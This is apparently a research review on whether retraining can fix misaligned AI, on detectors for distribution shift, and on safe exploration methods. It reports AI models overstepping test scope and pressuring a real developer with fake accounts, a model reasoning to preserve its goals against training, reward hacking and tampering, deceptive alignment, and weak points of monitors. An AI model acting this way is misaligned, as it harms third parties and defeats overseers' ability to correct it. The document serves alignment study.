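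A deceptive policy would also have to consider how its actions affect its own training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found reasoning of this kind in GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, during standard behavioural tests. The model occasionally reasoned that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account in deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tests mentioned neither training nor future models.

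In these examples the model seemed to protect goals it believed its developers wanted, so these are not cases of deceptive alignment. But the same reasoning could protect a bad goal, and Leike's remedy assumes that retraining can change a policy's goal. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. They want developers to search for it throughout training, because a policy may already have preserved its original goal by the final version.

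### Acts that retraining cannot undo

An incident in July 2026 shows how a model can do harm before it is corrected. The AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

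In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

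Most discussion of evaluation awareness concerns models that behave better because they recognise a test. Here a model behaved worse while reasoning that it was in one, and the consequences were real. It could have behaved this way without a hidden long-term goal. But observing the behaviour, scoring it and retraining the model would have come too late for the people affected. Restricting what the model could reach would have protected them even if nobody understood its goals, and the institute no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

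Newer models behaved better, which might mean that retraining works. XenoSpectrum reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because training improved or because the models were aware of the test. Better scores on the same kind of test cannot settle this, because either cause would produce them.

### Leike's view in 2026

When Leike proposed the reduction, he had not yet seen a convincing case of inner misalignment emerging in a language model. He thought the most important research milestone was to produce a failure that would surprise machine-learning practitioners, and he did not think his own examples would. *Alignment is not solved*, his January 2026 essay, neither repeats the argument nor retracts it, but it does describe his worry in early 2025, when several models trained with heavy reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests or deceived people.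 He wrote an internal memo at Anthropic about the danger at the time.

By his account, the memo aged badly because simple remedies worked. Anthropic has one AI agent put a model into difficult scenarios, such as an imminent shutdown, and try to provoke misbehaviour, while another model judges the result. Researchers then add training data aimed at the failures. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, harmful behaviour by agents in such scenarios fell to almost zero. He proposed much the same cycle of evaluation and retraining in 2022, but here the researchers construct the scenarios instead of waiting for the inputs to shift.

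The obvious objection is that the models may have learned to recognise the scenarios. Leike answered that Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. The model became less aware and also less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding bad behaviour, one would expect more of it to appear. He concluded that awareness had a fairly minor effect compared with the progress in alignment. This is good evidence, but only about one model from November 2025. Anthropic's later models recognise tests more often, and Leike said he could not speak for other companies' models.

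He is less confident about models whose actions people no longer understand. He wrote that training them would feel like improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Developers would then lack the trustworthy evaluation that, in his 2022 argument, the repair depends on. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, agrees that overseeing systems smarter than humans is the crucial problem and that it remains untested.

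Leike still proposes to get around this by having AI do the alignment research. The first such system would need only roughly human ability, so people could still read its work, and it would then help to align its successors. He expects current models to reach this point through many small improvements, which would give developers time to adapt their safeguards. A reader of his 2022 essay had objected that alignment might always lag behind capabilities, and Leike now acknowledges a version of this risk. He wrote that as AI takes over more AI research, capabilities might improve much faster, which might leave little time to learn how to align superintelligence.

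## Detecting when a system has left its training distribution

Leike's remedy for inner misalignment depends on someone noticing when a model's inputs have changed. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Researchers have studied such detectors for years in areas like image classification, but much less in agents, as Plaut notes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley.

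### What to monitor at each level

A recursive scheme contains several models whose inputs can change, and for different reasons. Take a programming agent and its critic:

| Model | What it receives | What can change its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Programming agent (the policy) | Requests | Users ask for new kinds of program |
| Critic (the assistant) | Requests and code | New requests, or an agent that writes different code |
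| Reward model for code | Requests and code | New requests, or an agent that writes different code |
| Reward model for criticisms | Code and criticisms | Any of these, or a critic that writes different criticisms |

Every update to the programming agent changes the other three models' inputs, even if users keep making the same requests, so a monitor that checks only the requests would miss the change.

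Leike and colleagues consider distributional shift a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy. If the policy fails on new inputs but the reward model still works, developers can sometimes repair the policy by training it further. If the reward model fails, further training teaches the policy the reward model's mistakes. The reward model must also score situations correctly before the policy has visited them (off-policy accuracy). Otherwise, its rewards can't guide the policy toward good actions it hasn't tried or away from bad ones.

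Common neural networks extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data, so the predicted reward can grow without limit. Suppose a reward model was trained on answers of 50 to 200 words and learned that every extra 50 words is worth half a point. If it extends that pattern, it will score a 5,000-word answer 48 points higher than a 200-word one. Leike and colleagues knew of no principled solution. They suggested widening the training data to cover all relevant cases, or detecting unfamiliar inputs and deferring to a person.

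### How reward models cope with unfamiliar inputs

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models lose accuracy on both unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses, and that unfamiliar responses reduce accuracy more. This is unfortunate because reinforcement learning changes the responses.

The size of a shift is a poor guide to the harm it does. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) describes 69 shifts, some of them extreme, which reward models based on Meta's LLaMA handled remarkably well. But the same kind of model often failed when a prompt offered "$100" for a wrong answer. This is partly because the reward models tended to prefer text that resembled ordinary internet writing, a preference that usually, but not always, favors responses that follow the instruction. Even techniques that used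 the models' internal representations did about as well as guessing, or worse, on 6 of 15 shifts. A detector that measured only how different an input looked could therefore flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones.

Newer reward models still have trouble with preferences that differ between users. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 of them on such preferences, and the best chose correctly in 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

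A system trained to score agents' work seems to generalise less well to new kinds of task than to new models. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a system to score language-model agents' attempts at tasks, and measured its accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its accuracy was about 0.86 on attempts by familiar models. On attempts by an unfamiliar model, it was 0.80 after training on attempts by one other model and 0.84 after training on attempts by two. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the system did no better than a version without this training.

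Distribution shift does not always break a reward model, however. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted an AI judge's confidence using answers from four models, then froze the judge and used it to train a fifth model, the policy. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed four to six percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. But the policy was small, the questions had known answers, and a longer run would have given the policy more time to find an exploit.

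### Disagreement between reward models

A common detector uses an ensemble of reward models that differ in their training data or random starting values. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a version in which each member scores the same prompt and response, and the standard deviation of the scores measures uncertainty. If five members score one answer 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the standard deviation is 0.14. If they score another −1.0, −0.5, 1.0, 2.5 and 3.0, it is 1.58. Both answers average 1.0, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the second.

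The reward models in an ensemble also need a common zero point, because preferences determine only the gaps between scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

One study tested how much ensembles help by pretraining five language models that differed only in their random seed, then turning each into five reward models, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Disagreement grew further as reinforcement learning changed the policy, so it could serve as a signal of distribution shift.

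Averaging the scores also made the reward harder to exploit. In one test, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those of the starting policy 85% of the time. An ensemble with five separate pretraining runs raised this to 90%, while one whose members shared a pretraining run reached only 87%.

### Mistakes that all members share

Reinforcement learning against these ensembles still produced reward hacking. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of answers contained lists. After training, about 50% did, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from one of three members used alone. Models trained to write high-quality summaries doubled their length, and models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries that left out numbers. The ensemble members all rewarded these patterns, so their scores differed little. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles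 estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. Let each judge's error be c + u, where c is an error that all J judges share and u is the judge's own independent error. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and

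expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u),

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. The shared error c does not appear in the second line. With invented numbers for five judges:

| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly independent errors | 0 | 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Mostly shared errors | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.1 |

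The second panel disagrees a tenth as much, but its average has four times the error variance. No calculation on the scores alone can fix this. If five judges all give an answer 3 points, it may be worth 3, or it may be worth 1 and all five overrated it by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so Afrin and Shihab conclude that telling them apart requires outside evidence of quality.

Outside evidence is hardest to get where people most need help. When Afrin and Shihab used two AI judges from different model families as outside evidence, the judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on school maths problems but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On those prompts, answers that one judge scored higher tended to get lower scores from the other.

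Adding more judges helps only with errors that the judges make independently. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of n unbiased reward models grows, the resulting policy approaches the best achievable one, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, the policy approaches the one that the biased reward favours. In an experiment on maths problems, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that training against several evaluators gave a smoother reward than training against one, but accuracy still fell late in training while the reward kept rising.

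An alarm triggered by disagreement between judges would miss errors they all make. In Kohli's experiment, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs, and about 29 of those unanimous verdicts were wrong.

### Distance from familiar examples

Another type of detector ignores the scores and looks at the reward model's internal representation of a response, which is a list of numbers. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, collect the representations of many responses from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. They calculate the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The distance of a new representation s is then

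D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar examples vary little. If the representations of familiar examples follow a bell curve, statistical theory gives the distance that only 1% of them exceed, and any input beyond that distance triggers an alarm. When each representation consists of two numbers, the threshold is 3.03.

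Suppose that for the slot machines that display two numbers, the average of the two numbers in training has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, and the numbers differ by only about 0.1. A machine that shows 9 and 9 has a distance of 1.6, which is ordinary. A machine that shows 8 and 2 has a distance of 60, although both numbers are common on their own, because training machines never showed such different numbers together.

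Miao and colleagues found that reward-hacked responses stood out in this way across four language models and 15 datasets. During training, they track the share of responses that trigger the alarm and stop early if it rises. But they relied on GPT-4 to identify the reward-hacked responses. They also saw the effect only in reward models they had trained to discard information irrelevant to preferences, not in standard ones.

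A detector cannot use information that the policy's representation leaves out. For example, the slot-machine policy that learned to use only the second number may not represent the first. A detector relying on that representation would then receive only the 2 from "8 and 2", and would not flag the input because 2 is 1.2 standard deviations from the average.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found that a detector's performance depended heavily on which features it used. The researchers made reward models change their preferences by adding fake editorial comments to the answers, such as a verdict that the answer was inaccurate. On new kinds of comment, a detector that used the reward model's raw internal features performed close to chance. It did much better with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts.

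Distance also does not distinguish bad answers from good new ones. AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol would have looked unfamiliar too.

### Where to set the threshold

The bell-curve assumption may be wrong, so a threshold based on it may produce far more false alarms than intended. Conformal methods avoid the assumption by ranking a new input's score among scores from familiar inputs that the detector did not train on. With n such calibration scores, the new input gets

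p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1),

and an alarm goes off if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate that the developers accept. With 999 calibration scores and α = 1%, the alarm goes off if no more than nine of them are as high as the new one. Any unfamiliarity score can go in, including ensemble disagreement or Mahalanobis distance.

With a conformal threshold on the disagreement between reward models, an input from the same distribution as the calibration inputs causes a false alarm with probability at most α, but there is no guarantee of how many shifted inputs the threshold will catch. If all the reward models overrate lists, they will disagree little about a list, and the threshold will classify it as familiar. The steps of one agent's work also resemble each other, so false alarms may cluster even if their average rate is correct.

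### Most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when distribution shifts are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 steps, 100 of them outside the training distribution, and the detector flags 95% of those 100 steps and 1% of the rest. It then raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

| | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 9,999 |
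| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. To make about half of them real, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% without missing more shifts. Requiring two detectors to agree would achieve that rate if their errors were independent, and would still catch about 90 of the 100 shifted steps. But two detectors that use the same reward model probably share many errors.

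Lasting shifts are much easier to notice. Normally, 1,000 steps produce about ten alarms. If 5% of the inputs are shifted, they produce about 57, so the total shows that something has changed without anyone examining individual alarms. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends tracking overall figures, such as the distribution of scores and how often verifiers disagree, together with examples that earn a high reward but do poorly on independent checks. Overall figures don't help with the 100 shifted steps in a million, because these would bring the total to about 10,094 alarms, and the normal total is 10,000, give or take about 100.

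### The agent that ran past the coin

Some of the best evidence on detecting wrong goals comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding enemies skilfully. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a wrong goal that coincided with the right one in training.

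Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent could ask for help in time. A second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, stood in for a human supervisor. They first had the agent ask for help when its uncertainty about what to do passed thresholds based on its uncertainty in training. It rarely asked when it came to the coin, and it made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin.

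A threshold that would have triggered requests on 20% of training steps also triggered them on about 20% of steps in the changed game. So the agent was hardly less confident overall, although it was now pursuing the wrong goal. A more sophisticated anomaly detector, which examined either the game image or the agent's internal representation, did about as well as making requests at random.

To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two systems on the changed game to decide when to ask. The one given the game image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The researchers concluded that the agent's representation did not include the coin. Running right had always earned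 the reward, so the agent had never needed to represent the coin.

Plaut reports a later version in which the supervisor takes over for the rest of the level. Two simple rules did best: asking for help when the agent's most likely action has a low probability, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. An ensemble and the anomaly detector did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask.

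The fixed probability works because an agent with the wrong goal takes longer to finish. An agent that asks on 0.5% of steps has a 39% chance of asking during a 100-step level, and a 92% chance during one where it is stuck for 500 steps. Plaut points out that this depends on the wrong goal being harmless. If touching the wall destroyed something valuable, most requests would come too late.

### A wrong goal can have ordinary inputs

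Moving the coin alters only a few pixels but changes what the agent should do, whereas a new background would alter almost every pixel and leave the task the same. The agent had been running to the wall all along, so its own goal did not change when the coin moved. The new levels only made that goal visible.

Further training can also change which goal a model pursues without introducing new questions. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), a language model could follow either of two policies, Alice and Bob, each suited to one set of questions. Reinforcement learning on Bob's set reduced the model's accuracy on Alice's set to 0%, although both sets contained the same underlying questions. Measurements of which policy the model was following indicated that it could still answer the questions but now behaved like Bob everywhere. A detector that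 compared only the content of the questions would have missed this change.

Deceptive alignment is even harder to detect, because the task may stay the same except for one detail that the policy uses to recognise when nobody is checking, and the detector's designers may never have thought of that detail.

### Evidence from language-model agents

Plaut knew of no systematic study of goal misgeneralisation in language models. One obstacle is that the models' training data are enormous and usually secret, so outside researchers cannot easily tell which inputs are unfamiliar to a model. Researchers constructed the experiment with Alice and Bob as a demonstration, so it does not show how often such failures arise on their own.

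*Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds that the evidence for reward models that check each step of an agent's work comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can assess each step separately. This evidence does not show that such models detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task, in which every step may look reasonable. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies whether researchers can instead predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how it was trained. It covers more than 100 training procedures and over 250 unfamiliar environments, but such work on language models is at an early stage.

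Language models' output probabilities contain some usable information about their uncertainty. Plaut and two co-authors tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Those fine-tuned for chat were badly calibrated, meaning the probabilities they gave their answers didn't match how often those answers were right. But answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be right, especially in more capable models. Developers can therefore set a confidence threshold by testing how often a model is right at each level of confidence.

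In another experiment that Plaut describes, researchers told agents to stop if they could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Across 12 models and 144 simulated tasks, this raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. An AI model assigned the scores. The researchers had not yet compared the instruction with a general reminder to be careful, so the option to stop may not explain the whole gain. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends the approach for training cautious agents and does not expect it to catch agents that are already misaligned.

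### What happens after an alarm

Leike and colleagues propose that the agent defer to a person or choose a cautious action when uncertainty is high. When the agent defers, the person judges the new case, the reward model learns from that judgement, and the policy trains on the corrected scores.

There is some evidence from the game CoinRun that retraining can work without covering every possible case. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to reach them anywhere in the level. However, the researchers already knew that they had to vary the coin's position.

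In a recursive scheme, the person may need an assistant to judge the new case, which may also be outside the assistant's training distribution. If a programming agent starts to write a new kind of code, its critic has to read that code. Developers should therefore check the critic's reports on a few cases, and retrain it if necessary, before they collect new labels. Otherwise the labels could repeat the critic's mistakes, and the reward model would learn those mistakes.

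Detectors may also be a poor way to choose which cases people should label. Afrin and Shihab cite an experiment by Gleave and Irving in which a language reward model trained on examples chosen by ensemble disagreement did no better than one trained on examples chosen at random.

If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, the 10,094 alarms in the example take 841 hours to review, or almost nine hours for each real shift found. An agent that takes one step per second would finish a million steps in under 12 days, but stopping at every alarm for a single reviewer working around the clock would add another 35 days. Plaut warns that people may be too slow to approve actions in time, so the agent needs something safe to do while it waits.

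## Exploring safely while the reward model is still learning

Even an agent that stops at every alarm has to learn which actions are dangerous. A reward model usually learns this after the policy does something bad and a person gives it a low rating. That is fine for a clumsy summary but not for an email that reveals a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, because the first such email already does the harm. The 2018 proposal for recursive reward modelling lists other outcomes that an agent must avoid altogether, such as a cooking robot using poisonous ingredients. Researchers mostly avoid the problem by training agents in simulations, which they can restart after a disaster.

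An agent needs a reward model with good off-policy accuracy to avoid a disaster it has never caused, so people have to judge behaviour that has not happened.

### Feedback on imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, including Leike, 2019) describes a way to collect such judgements, called ReQueST. The software first uses recordings of behaviour in the environment to learn an environment model, which predicts what each action will lead to. It then uses this model to generate imagined sequences of behaviour, called trajectories. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model learns from the labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned. The agent then plans by trying out actions in the environment model, and carries out those with the highest predicted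 reward.

Most random trajectories would teach the reward model little, so the software searches for a trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ·log p(τ),

where J(τ) measures how informative the trajectory is, p(τ) is its probability according to the environment model, and λ sets how much realism matters. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J:

| Behaviour the software looks for | Purpose |
|---|---|
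| Several reward models disagree about it | Settle doubtful cases |
| It has a high predicted reward | Expose reward hacking before the agent acts |
| It has a low predicted reward | Collect examples of danger |
| It differs from all earlier examples | Cover a wider range of cases |

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. It started in a corner far from the trap during training, and in the opposite corner, close to the trap, afterwards. Reward models trained on the agent's real behaviour did not learn that any position was unsafe, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap. The method also exposed a case of reward hacking, in which an early reward model predicted high rewards beyond the goal, in the far corner of the map. Labels on imagined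 visits to that corner corrected the model.

This result depended on favourable conditions. The users were programs with access to the true rewards. The researchers had also written the environment model for this map by hand, and they let the software generate hypothetical situations with the agent at any position, even one the agent could not reach in a single step. The software could therefore request feedback about the trap without anyone having to discover that part of the map.

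In a car-racing game, the software had to learn the environment model from images. ReQueST again did better than training on real behaviour, but only realistic trajectories worked well. The environment model was learned from recordings of random driving, which would be dangerous with a real car. Reddy and colleagues reply that one environment model can serve many tasks, so the danger arises only once, and that safe demonstrations by experts could replace the random driving.

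### Human contractors and a cliff edge

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people and safer starting data. Their agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena, with instructions to avoid the edge. The environment model learned from their recordings. Contractors then spent another ten hours watching clips generated by the model and drawing a curve for each to show how the reward should rise and fall.

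The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. Depending on the size of the arena, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all caused by contractors' mistakes. When the researchers removed the recordings with falls and repeated the process, the new agent was about as safe, so the environment model did not need examples of real accidents.

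In another version, the distance between two blocks determined the ordinary agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart instead of collecting apples, which is reward tampering. Contractors gave low ratings to imagined clips in which the agent came close to the blocks, and only the ReQueST agent could do the task.

Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes some people can explore safely, which may be true of only a few experts if the task is flying a helicopter. The method also relies to some extent on the existence of nearly unsafe states, where the agent can learn to turn back. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor passes through no such state before dropping it. People must also recognise danger when they see it, and a future AI system might tamper with its reward in ways they cannot recognise. Rahtz and colleagues therefore call for progress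 on scalable oversight, including recursive reward modelling. Reddy and colleagues suggest using ReQueST within a recursive scheme for tasks such as managing public transport, where users may need help to judge an imagined plan.

An accurate environment model would also let people test the finished agent before releasing it. The models in this experiment did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real arena closely enough to allow this. Planning was also slow, taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines to compute 15 seconds of play.

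### Why a penalty may not be enough

The simplest way to discourage a dangerous action is to subtract points for it. Suppose a dangerous shortcut is worth 10 points and a safe path is worth 3. With a penalty of 5, the shortcut still earns 5 points, so the agent takes it. A penalty above 7 would change its choice, but only if the reward model scores both routes correctly. If the model overrates the shortcut at 20, even a penalty of 15 is too small. Blocking the shortcut leaves only the safe path, whatever the reward model predicts.

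Large penalties can also disrupt learning. Rahtz and colleagues gave the ordinary agent one point per apple and subtracted one for each fall. When they subtracted five or ten instead, training failed to converge.

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps reward and danger separate. The policy π has to

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d,

where E is the expected value under π, cost measures harm, and d is the amount of harm the designers will accept. In the example, let the shortcut have a cost of 1 and the safe path a cost of 0. If d is 0.1, the agent may take the shortcut 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. A limit on expected cost therefore does not rule out harm unless d is zero. For outcomes that must never occur, designers need d = 0 or a block on the action itself.

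Many methods satisfy the constraint only once training is complete, which is too late for safe exploration. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps to the cost limit, d, in every training episode. The agent begins with a cautious policy that is safe but not very good at the task. Before each new action, the software adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches d, the cautious policy takes over at once.

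Suppose the cost limit d is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 4. Ignoring the discount on later costs, it may try an action whose pessimistic cost estimate is 5, because the total would be 9. If the estimate is 7, the total would be 11, so the cautious policy takes over. Meanwhile, the new policy can make dangerous mistakes in a learned simulation, where each attempt ends when the cautious policy would have stepped in.

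Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method keeps expected cost within the limit throughout training. The proof requires a safe starting policy, an environment that responds smoothly to actions, and an environment model whose margins of error contain the truth. The designers supply the cost function, so the guarantee does not cover a harm they left out of it. Wendl and colleagues also tested the method on real hardware.

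### Adjusting caution after each mistake

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that does not need an environment model. At each step, an agent has several possible actions, one of which is a safe default such as doing nothing. A group of overseers, which may be weaker AI models, scores every action. The software then picks the action with the highest value of

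U − λ·Δ,

where U is the agent's own score for the action, Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for it differs from that overseer's score for the default, and λ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose the agent scores an action at 1.0 and the default at 0.3, and ten overseers each rate the two 0.1 apart, so Δ is 1. With λ at 0.5, the action gets 0.5 and beats the default. With λ at 0.8, it gets 0.2 and loses. The formula counts differences in either direction, so it also penalises an action that every overseer considers better than the default.

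After each step, the software observes the harm ℓ, between 0 and 1, and changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where α is the acceptable average harm and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, one harmful action (ℓ = 1) raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one (ℓ = 0) lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to undo the effect of one harmful one.

Overman and Bayati prove that average harm over n steps is at most

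α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ* is the level at which the agent always chooses the default. If λ* is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the limit after 300 steps is 8.7%, and it approaches 5% as the number of steps grows. The result holds even if the situations change or an opponent chooses them. However, the default must always be harmless, the overseers must score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, and the software must learn how much harm each action did. With noisy or delayed reports of harm, the guarantee becomes weaker but does not disappear.

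The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, and half the time they secretly told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch alongside four random files from the project. The quickest patch served as the safe default.

| How the software chose a patch | Chosen patches with a planted vulnerability | Problems solved |
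|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but staying safe meant solving far fewer problems. With a target of 5%, it solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than the safe default did, while always choosing the most thorough patch solved 17 points more. The researchers also knew which patches they had sabotaged, so they could report every harmful choice immediately. In a real project, a vulnerability might go unnoticed for years, and λ would keep falling in the meantime.

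More fundamentally, the system becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong. That is acceptable for frequent, minor harm, but too late for a catastrophe that must not happen even once. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with monitoring of individual actions.

### Asking before the first mistake

If an agent must choose between two unknown doors, one leading to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, it cannot choose safely by trial and error alone. It needs another source of information, such as a mentor. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when a mentor is enough.

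In one model of safe exploration, each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. Even a low average risk compounds over many steps, so an agent with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps. The agent can ask a mentor what to do at any step, but it should need to ask less and less often.

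Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent choose in the next. The agent can ask about only a small share of the regions and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, which accumulates over time.

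The positive result rules out such environments by assuming that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless. It also assumes that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The agent follows what it has learned in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. Over a long enough period, the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, so the agent may be reckless if the mentor is.

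"Long enough" can mean a very large number of steps. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the extra risk shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of steps. If we ignore a slowly growing logarithm, halving the bound takes 8 times as many steps when n is 1, but about two million times as many when n is 10. A language model represents its situation with thousands of numbers, so the theorem gives no useful figure for such a model, although a worst-case bound may be far too pessimistic.

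*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn high reward. On average, the agent's reward per step approaches the mentor's, even though some errors are permanent and nobody can reset the environment. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, but it has to measure how similar two situations are. Plaut does not intend the algorithm for practical use and concedes that measuring similarity perfectly is unrealistic. The agent that ran past the coin, for example, would have judged the changed level familiar because it did not represent the coin.

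*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) replaces the mentor with the option to do nothing. The agent tries its usual policy only in situations close enough to familiar ones and otherwise does nothing. Plaut explains that this works if doing nothing is always safe and rewards do not drop suddenly as situations become less familiar. Both conditions fail for a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, because letting go could break the cup.

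### Agents with real accounts

These guarantees depend on conditions that an agent with access to a company's email, files and bank account rarely meets. Developers can still use some of the underlying ideas without an accurate environment model.

One way to explore safely is to make actions reversible. An agent can edit a copy of the code, save an email as a draft, or move a file to a folder that the system empties after 30 days. People can then judge real outcomes and undo the bad ones, so ordinary reward modelling works again. Plaut prefers to ask whether an error is irreparable, since people can adequately repair some errors that they cannot reverse. For example, a company cannot take back a leaked password but can change it, whereas it has no similar remedy for leaked medical records.

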